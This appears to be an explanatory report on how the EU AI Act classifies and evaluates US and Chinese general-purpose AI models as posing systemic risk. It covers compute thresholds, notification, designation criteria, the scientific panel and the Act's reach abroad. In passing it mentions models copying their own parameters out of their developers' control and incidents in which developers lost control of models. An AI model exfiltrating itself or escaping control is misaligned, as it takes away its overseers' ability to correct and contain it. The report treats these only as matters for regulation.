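# How the EU Classifies and Evaluates US and Chinese AI Models as Posing Systemic Risk

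## The EU rules on general-purpose AI models and the bodies involved

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. In its overview *AI Act*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications. Chapter V deals with the large models on which such products are built. Its strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", and the Commission can apply them to a model whatever country its developer comes from.

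In practice that country is usually the United States or China. Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai). Mistral, in France, is the best-known European exception. In 2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. His question followed revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The companies the rules mostly concern have their staff and computers outside the EU and answer to governments that run their own evaluations.

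### Models, capabilities and systemic risk

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system that runs on a GPT model.

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines the terms that Chapter V relies on. A general-purpose AI model shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A language model that translates, writes code and summarises contracts clearly meets the definition, but a model that only detects tumours on X-rays does not, however well it does so.

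The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's guidelines give a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly 10^23 of them. The Commission allows for exceptions, so a model that meets these criteria may not qualify, and one that doesn't meet them still may.

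High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve. Suppose the best models on record can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A new model that does this equally well has high-impact capabilities, while one that can only write a convincing phishing email does not, at least on that count. Applying this definition depends on somebody having measured the leading models, but the Act provides a shortcut by presuming that any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

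Under the Act, a risk must meet three conditions to count as systemic. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission gives an example from the Act's preamble of a model that lowers the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons. If a model can help an untrained person do that work, every application built on it may have the same ability. The preamble also mentions disinformation at scale and problems with controlling autonomous models.

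The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether for money or for free, so a free download can count. The Commission explained in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a company has also placed its model on the market if it runs its own public product on it, such as a chatbot, even if it never licenses the model.

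### What providers must do

The European Commission's online text of *Article 53* lists duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, mostly concerning documentation. Providers must keep technical records for the authorities, give information to companies that want to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

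Systemic-risk status adds four duties under Article 55:

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document it.
- It must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use.
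- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it against unauthorised access, theft and leaks.

The European Commission interprets the duty to report serious incidents as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, the theft of a model's parameters, and a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control. Under this interpretation, an American developer would have to report a serious break-in at its data centre in Texas to the EU.

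Providers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from some of the documentation requirements in Article 53, but they lose that exemption once a model has systemic-risk status. This matters particularly for Chinese developers, several of which release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

The Act is vague about what counts as adequate evaluation or security, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap. Independent experts wrote the Code with input from companies and other interested groups. It was published on 10 July 2025, eight days before the Commission's guidelines, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers, while the third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic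 risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its mandatory duties. The European Commission notes in *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* that it and the member states have confirmed the Code as adequate for this purpose. Companies that do not sign, including some foreign developers, have the same duties, but under *Article 55* they must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. European harmonised standards would offer a firmer route, because a provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties that the standard covers.

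### The timetable

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate and fine. During that year, the AI Office mostly helped companies comply, collected information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The Office says it still prefers to start with these dialogues and to use its formal powers only if they do not resolve its concerns.

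Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The 2027 deadline can apply to products that look new, because the European Commission treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training) as a single model. A model released under a new name in late 2026 may therefore legally count as one from before August 2025 and still be in its transition period. This can depend on technical details that companies do not publish, so outsiders often cannot tell from a model's name and release date which duties already bind its provider.

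### The Commission, the AI Office and the EU's expert bodies

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, although people often talk about it as an independent regulator. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, one of the Commission's departments. Its staff investigate possible infringements, carry out evaluations and help prepare decisions, but the Commission makes the decisions. Under *Article 88*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission has exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V and must entrust the work to the Office. References to the "AI Office" in the Act legally mean the Commission.

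The Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington and Beijing, decides whether to formally declare that a model poses systemic risk, which is called designation, and whether to fine its provider. The team behind these decisions is fairly small. In June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in answer to Müller's question that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, Agence Europe reported.

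The Office draws on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work in universities. At least 80 percent must come from the EU or the neighbouring countries of the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission lists two members from the United States and one from China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, chairs the panel.

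The panel advises on how to classify and evaluate models. It can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose systemic risk, but only the Commission can designate the model in response. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and how well people can still monitor models.

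The AI Board consists mainly of representatives of the member states. It coordinates national authorities and advises on AI policy, with support from the AI Office, as the Commission explains in *European AI Office*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is separate from the AI Office, but its field overlaps with the security duties in Article 55. Neither the Board nor ENISA can designate a model or fine a provider under Chapter V.

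### The American and Chinese institutes

Many governments now have their own bodies for testing AI models. An American or Chinese developer's home-country institute is the one its government runs or backs.

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The institute is still formally part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

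It is harder to say who directs CAISSI in practice. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A month later, two former officials described an informal arrangement under which CAISSI staff report to a White House office. They spoke anonymously in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, but both describe a shift toward the White House. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* also put the center's budget at $10 million a year,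 about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. In 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before and after a model's release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its evaluations concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The EU's list is broader and includes risks to fundamental rights and society as a whole. The center also examines foreign models and has published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

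Part of CAISI's mandate, according to NIST, is to represent American interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The US body best placed to compare test results with the AI Office is therefore also responsible for resisting foreign rules that the US government considers excessive.

China has no single body that corresponds to CAISI. The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) treated it as the Chinese government's apparent response to other countries' safety institutes. However, its Chinese name translates as a research "network", and Singer, Elmgren and Guest trace it to leading Chinese experts in *How Some of China's Top AI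 Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). They also see it facing substantial domestic challenges. In July 2026 CnAISDA organised a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on evaluation and standards for frontier AI, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, also develops standards. In May 2026, its working group on AI safety brought together more than 350 people from over 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A national standard of this kind sets out what developers in general should do, rather than presenting a government finding about one particular model.

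## How a model is classified as posing systemic risk

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. For the first route, the provider must estimate how much computation its training takes and notify the Commission if the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission initiates the second route, which has no numerical minimum. This difference matters especially for Chinese developers, because the figures that DeepSeek and Z.ai have published put two of their best-known models below that threshold.

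### Estimating the training computation

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to count training compute. A provider may use any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

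One way to estimate training compute from the hardware is to multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed, and the average share of that speed they reach. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at half that speed, training took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks with 10,000 H100s.

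The other method starts from the model's design, and outsiders can use it too if the developer publishes two numbers. The formula is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from the way neural networks learn. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to correct the parameters takes about four more. Data matters as much as size here. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

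The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, in which every parameter helps process every token. DeepSeek-V3 and many other recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network processes any one token. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters. The Commission's more general method counts the operations in each pass through the network, and inactive parameters add none.

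The developers have published both numbers for these three models:

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimate (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek, China | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Z.ai, China | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta, US | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

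Llama is at almost four times the threshold, and both Chinese models are below it. The 30 percent margin does not change this. GLM-5 is closest to the threshold, and a figure 30 percent higher would still be only 8.9 × 10^24. The choice of N matters much more. Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

These estimates cover only pre-training, but the European Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities under the Act. This includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's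 answers.

GLM-5 would need another 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP of such work to reach the 10^25 threshold, nearly half the compute used in its pre-training. A developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, could conceivably use that much. Later versions can also add to the total. If Z.ai built GLM-5.2 on GLM-5's pre-training run, the two would legally be one model, and the additional training would count towards the same threshold.

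### Notifying the Commission

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the requirement or it becomes known that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so they can usually tell before training starts whether a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the model's compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider must track the model's compute during training and after release, in case later work raises the total above the threshold.

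Suppose an American company decides in January to train a model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and sell access to it in Europe in the autumn. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks, before the model exists. The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at it, including any approximations. The company files the notification through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52 does not require the company to wait for a reply before it starts training or releases the model.

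The rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission also expected companies that had trained, were training or were planning such a model on that date, for later release, to report it by 16 August.

The duty to notify is narrower than the legal definition of a model that poses systemic risk. Article 51 classifies any model with high-impact capabilities as posing systemic risk, however little compute its training took, and refers to benchmarks as one way to establish those capabilities. But the European Commission has to specify the benchmarks in a delegated act, a type of measure that updates or supplements details of a law. Until it does, the Commission says, a company has to notify it only if a model passes the compute threshold or if the company makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A company could therefore train an exceptionally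 capable model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, and, on a literal reading of Article 51, have all the duties of a systemic-risk provider without having to tell the Commission that the model exists. In practice, the model's status would probably stay unclear until the Commission made a decision.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. Article 52 treats this as an exception, and the provider has to supply the evidence.

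A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. It strongly advises adding any other information relevant to capabilities, such as the architecture, the training techniques and the tools the model is expected to use. The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider should have an easier case with a model trained on 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than with one trained on 10^26. The bar is high because the arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

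This could work for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Its training compute is far above the threshold, but Meta released it in July 2024 and newer models have long since overtaken it. Because the release came before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply. If Meta notified the Commission in 2027, it could argue that the model was by then far from the most advanced.

A provider can also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission has made this difficult and gives no example of an argument that would succeed. It does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason, because in its view the model still poses the risk and the provider must keep managing it. A company therefore cannot avoid the classification by training its model to refuse questions about pathogens, although it can count the refusals toward the risk reduction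 that Article 55 requires.

If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft of its decision. The provider has a right to respond and to see its file, subject to the protection of confidential information, and the Commission must give reasons for its final decision. The provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since the model first met the condition, so a company that stops complying while it waits takes a considerable risk.

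An acceptance can be temporary. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the information behind the decision turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the second route.

### Criticism of the compute threshold

The European Commission says the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that training a model with that much compute costs tens of millions of euros. The threshold is practical because a company can calculate its model's training compute before there is a model to test, and without first settling what counts as a dangerous capability. But the Commission called compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when choosing it for a separate rule of thumb on what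 counts as a general-purpose model.

One reason is that as algorithms and data improve, developers can get the same capabilities from less computation. GLM-5 is far better at programming than Llama 3.1 405B, although its pre-training took less than a fifth of the compute. Only the Llama model is above the threshold. In a 2024 paper on compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that a fixed number is therefore a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

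The counting rules add to the problem when a developer uses distillation, which means training a new model to imitate a stronger "parent" model. The European Commission lets providers leave out the compute used to train the parent, but they must count the compute used to generate private training data with it. Suppose the parent has 400 billion active parameters and took 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens with it takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a new model with 30 billion active parameters on ten trillion tokens in total adds 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The sum is about a quarter of the threshold, even though the new model gets part of its ability from a parent whose training compute was ten times the threshold.

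If the developer discarded nine tokens for every one it kept, it would have to count the generation of all ten trillion tokens, and the total would rise to 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold. A developer that generates data with another company's closed model may not know how many active parameters that model has, and would then have to approximate.

A second criticism is that the 10^25 threshold excludes compute spent at run time, when people use the model. Many current models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often solve harder problems when they have more time. The Act counts only computation meant to improve a model before deployment, so run-time compute does not bring a model closer to the threshold unless the provider uses the answers to train it further. A model might find a security flaw only if it works for an hour instead of ten seconds, but its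 training compute is the same in both cases.

In another 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter to select models for closer examination, a role that does not require them to measure risk precisely. The Act uses its threshold this way for models above it, whose providers can present evidence against the presumption of systemic risk. It has no matching procedure for models below the threshold, whose providers do not have to show anything. If an efficient Chinese model below the threshold is as capable as the leading American ones, the filter will miss it, and the Commission has to find it by other means.

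Some of the alternatives come from studies published by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The centre coordinated a pool of experts on general-purpose models between September 2024 and June 2025, and published six external studies on the subject in October 2025. One study proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, one considers a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk, and one examines what safety benchmarks can contribute. Another suggests using changes in a model's behaviour to decide whether a modified version counts as a new model.

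Testing capabilities directly would help with both efficient training and run-time compute, because testers could give a model the time and tools that its users have. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so early notifications would have to rely on forecasts. Developers might also train their models on material that resembles the tests, and someone would have to keep measuring the leading models, since the legal definition depends on them. Reach is simpler to count but becomes known only after release, and a model can be popular without being very capable. Using these measures alongside compute seems more sensible than replacing it, at least for models still in training. The Joint Research Centre's work informed the Commission's guidelines, which use compute for now and leave open the use of benchmarks later.

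The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to adopt delegated acts when they are necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original threshold. Lowering it to 5 × 10^24 would cover GLM-5 but not DeepSeek-V3. It would also cover weaker models trained with that much compute, and their providers would then have to notify the Commission and argue that their models do not pose systemic risk.

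### Designation by the Commission

Designation is the Act's main way to cover models that the threshold misses. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with less compute than the threshold may still pose systemic risk. Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Commission does not have to show that the provider did anything wrong. The provider's additional duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision.

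The Commission can also designate a model because its provider failed to give the required notification. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, which may be long before the designation, and the Commission may fine the provider. If a company finishes training a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March, does not report it, and receives a designation in November, it has been in breach since at least March. A company whose model took 7 × 10^24 FLOP and was designated on the same day in November would not have been in breach before then.

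When the Commission designates a model under Article 52(4), it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The model must have "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, so it might qualify through its reach even if it is not among the most capable. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an overall assessment. The Act has no scoring system and does not require a model to meet a set number of criteria.

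### The Annex XIII criteria applied to GLM-5

GLM-5 is a useful test case because it is recent, Chinese and below the compute threshold. The first criterion in the European Union's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) is the number of parameters. GLM-5 has 744 billion in total, far more than Llama 3.1 405B, although only 40 billion are active at a time. The criteria do not specify which number to use. The total seems the more natural reading of "the number of parameters of the model", and it favours designation.

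The second criterion is the quality or size of the training data. GLM-5's dataset contains 28.5 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as Llama's. Quality is harder for outsiders to judge, and the Commission would probably have to ask Z.ai for details.

Compute is also the third criterion, but without a threshold, so the Commission can take into account that GLM-5 reached about two thirds of 10^25 in pre-training alone. It can also use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training, which could be useful when a developer does not publish enough to calculate compute directly.

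The fourth criterion concerns the kinds of input and output a model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each. A relatively small model that designs proteins could matter here even if it was mediocre at everything else. GLM-5's text and code capabilities are also relevant, since the European Commission considers that language gives a model a wider range of capabilities than any other type of output.

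The fifth criterion covers benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous it is, and what tools it can use. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for the models that typically underlie AI agents. This criterion probably provides the strongest case for designating GLM-5, because Z.ai built it to carry out long software tasks with tools. The Commission would still have to compare it with the most advanced models. GLM-5's lower training compute would hardly matter if it could complete the same cyberattacks as the leading American models, but if it regularly failed where they succeeded, the Commission would need to rely more on its impact.

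The sixth criterion is the model's impact on the EU market through its reach. The annex presumes a high impact once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption covers only the sixth criterion, so the Commission must still make the overall assessment.

The number of registered business users is difficult to apply to an open-weight model. Z.ai can count the businesses that pay for access through its own service. But a business that downloads GLM-5 and runs it on its own servers may never register with anyone, and one that uses it through an American cloud company is registered with that company. Ten thousand European firms could depend on the model while Z.ai had only a few hundred on record. The annex gives no guidance on these cases, so the Commission would have to look for other evidence of reach or give more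 weight to capabilities.

The last criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold. It has the same weakness with open-weight models, but it fits a company such as DeepSeek better, since DeepSeek runs its own popular chatbot, whose users have accounts.

GLM-5's published figures would give the Commission a reasonable basis for looking into the model, but not enough to designate it. The size of the model and its dataset suggest that it may pose systemic risk, but the decision would probably depend on its capabilities and reach, which can't be inferred from the training figures Z.ai published. Article 52 also lets the Commission update the annex by delegated act, so it could clarify how to count active parameters or users of open-weight models.

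### Qualified alerts

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel can send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The alert must identify a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

The only alerts Article 52(4) mentions as a basis for designation are those about concrete risks. This is odd, since an alert that a model meets the conditions for systemic-risk status seems a more obvious reason to designate it. The omission probably has little practical effect, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative.

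The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, which means at least 31 of the current 60. Members can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office. They can also gather evidence at hearings with outside groups. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise it.

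The panel cannot itself demand documents from a company. A member leading one of its tasks can ask the AI Office to arrange a request for information if at least a third of the panel authorises it. The Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the lead member and contributors to that task may see them. Most of the 31 or more members who vote for an alert may therefore have to rely on public evidence and their colleagues' account of the confidential material.

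The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert once it is complete, though it can pause this period by asking for more information. It then either closes the alert or decides to use the Commission's powers to request information, evaluate the model or require measures. It must inform the AI Board before using those powers. The regulation sets no deadline for designation, so an alert about a Chinese open-weight model could quickly lead to questions for its developer but leave the model's legal status undecided for months.

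### Reassessment and the public list

Apart from going to court, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation under Article 52(4), but only six months or more after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. For example, if the Commission designated a model on 1 March, the provider could apply from 1 September and point out that several newer models had far surpassed it.

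Under Article 52, the Commission must take a provider's request for reassessment into account and "may decide to reassess" the model, but it is not required to. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before applying again. A designation has no expiry date, so a model that was at the frontier when the Commission designated it keeps its status until the Commission decides otherwise.

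Article 52 offers a procedure for removing a model from the systemic-risk category only if the model was designated under Annex XIII. A provider whose model was classified because it met the compute threshold is supposed to present its arguments against classification with its notification. The article has no procedure for removing that model two years later because newer models have surpassed it. A company that notifies early, while its model is among the best, may therefore be in a worse position than one whose older model had until 2027 to comply.

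Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The list must include models classified by either route, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first version. A business choosing between two models could use the list to see which provider has the additional duties, and researchers could check whether their compute estimates match the official classification.

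### Designations, alerts and the list by December 2026

No official source confirms that the European Commission had designated any model, received a qualified alert or published its list of models with systemic risk by early December 2026. The Commission's online text of Article 52 does not link to a list. Its page on the scientific panel, last updated on 5 November, describes the panel's power to issue alerts but does not mention any having been issued.

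In the most recent official account, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026), the European Commission reports that the AI Office told the panel about its first enforcement actions. The panel had also contributed questions to the Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which developers lost control of models. The Commission mentions neither a designation nor an alert, and the requests required neither, because it can request information from any provider of a general-purpose model.

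Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its scientific panel during the year before its full investigative powers began in August 2026. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten months of that year-long period.

One legal-research website says that the Commission designated three models in May 2026, but without an official source this is not good evidence that a designation took place. The Commission's pages on Article 52 and on the panel's work list no such decision, and press reports from the same month say that it had not used the power. The rules on designation had applied since August 2025, so the timing is possible, but the panel did not yet exist and the Commission would have had to act on its own initiative.

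Some models may have systemic-risk status even though no designation has been recorded, because any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have it without a Commission decision. Providers have had to notify the Commission of new models above this threshold since August 2025. Until the Commission publishes its list, however, outsiders have to work out which models qualify, and they can do so only where the developer has disclosed enough about the training.

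## How the rules reach developers in the United States and China

A model's classification matters only if the AI Act applies to the company behind it. Under Article 2, this depends on where the company supplies the model. The European Commission explains in its July 2025 guidelines that anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market can be its provider, wherever they are based. A developer in Hangzhou that sells access to its model in Lyon therefore has duties under the Act, but a developer has none for a model it sells only to Canadians, even if it is based in Lyon.

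### Five ways to supply a model

In the Commission's view, a developer places a model on the market when it first offers customers in the EU a paid programming interface, which lets them send requests to the model on the developer's computers. The same is true when it first offers the model through a cloud service or as a copy installed on a customer's own servers. None of these requires a general release, so a contract with one European bank might be enough, although the Commission does not discuss how many customers it takes.

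When another company builds a product on a developer's model, that company's decision to sell in the EU can give the developer European duties. If an American developer supplies its model to a software company in Spain, the developer is the provider of the model and the Spanish company is the provider of the finished system. If the customer is instead in Texas and later sells its product in Spain, the European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from the day the product is, and the developer is still the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the Texan company becomes the provider of the model.

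Posting open weights on a public site also counts as placing the model on the EU market if people in the EU can download them. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, so Hugging Face, the largest such site, does not take on DeepSeek's duties by hosting its files. Non-commercial uploads do not count, but the Commission does not explain in its guidelines when a free upload, for example by a university laboratory, is non-commercial.

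A model that its developer closes to EU users should fall outside the rules, since nobody supplies it there. But the Commission discusses exclusion only for models that other companies build into products, and it does not say what a developer must do to make the exclusion clear. For a chatbot, blocking European internet addresses and refusing European customers would presumably be enough, even if a few people got around the block. Open weights are a harder case because a licence can forbid use in the EU while people there can still download the file. The guidelines do not settle whether the licence or the download counts.

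The Commission also treats a model that a developer uses only internally as placed on the market if it is used in a process that is essential for providing a product or service to others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. If an American company never releases its strongest model but uses it to screen every request to its public chatbot for abuse, that model would probably count. A model that only helps researchers plan experiments probably would not. It is less clear whether a model that writes most of the chatbot's code would count.

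The legal basis for covering internal use is weaker than for the other four cases. The Act defines placing a model on the market as a form of supply, and a company that keeps a model on its own computers does not obviously supply it to anyone. The Commission appears to rely on the Act's preamble, which exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. It infers that other internal uses are covered.

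### Authorised representatives and the open-source exemption

Article 54 requires a company based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. The Office can write to the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why.

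A large American developer can give this job to a European subsidiary, while a Chinese start-up without one has to find somebody else, such as a law firm. In both cases, the provider must still evaluate the model and reduce its risks, and must pay any fine for failing to do so.

Providers of free and open-source models do not need a representative and are exempt from the two documentation duties in Article 53. Under the European Commission's strict interpretation of the conditions, anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the developer must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. Licences that limit use to research or require extra permission above a certain number of users do not qualify. Optional paid services are acceptable, so DeepSeek's paid programming interface should not disqualify it from the exemption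 as long as the same model is free to download.

The Commission says the exemption exists because open models help research and the economy, and because publishing a model already gives much of the transparency that the documentation is meant to provide. But publishing the weights reveals little about the training data, so open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

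Neither reason is strong once a model poses systemic risk, which is when the exemption ends. Anyone can examine the weights of a model that is good at cyberattacks, but the weights do not show whether the developer tested for that ability or what it did about the results. Openness may also add to the risk, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

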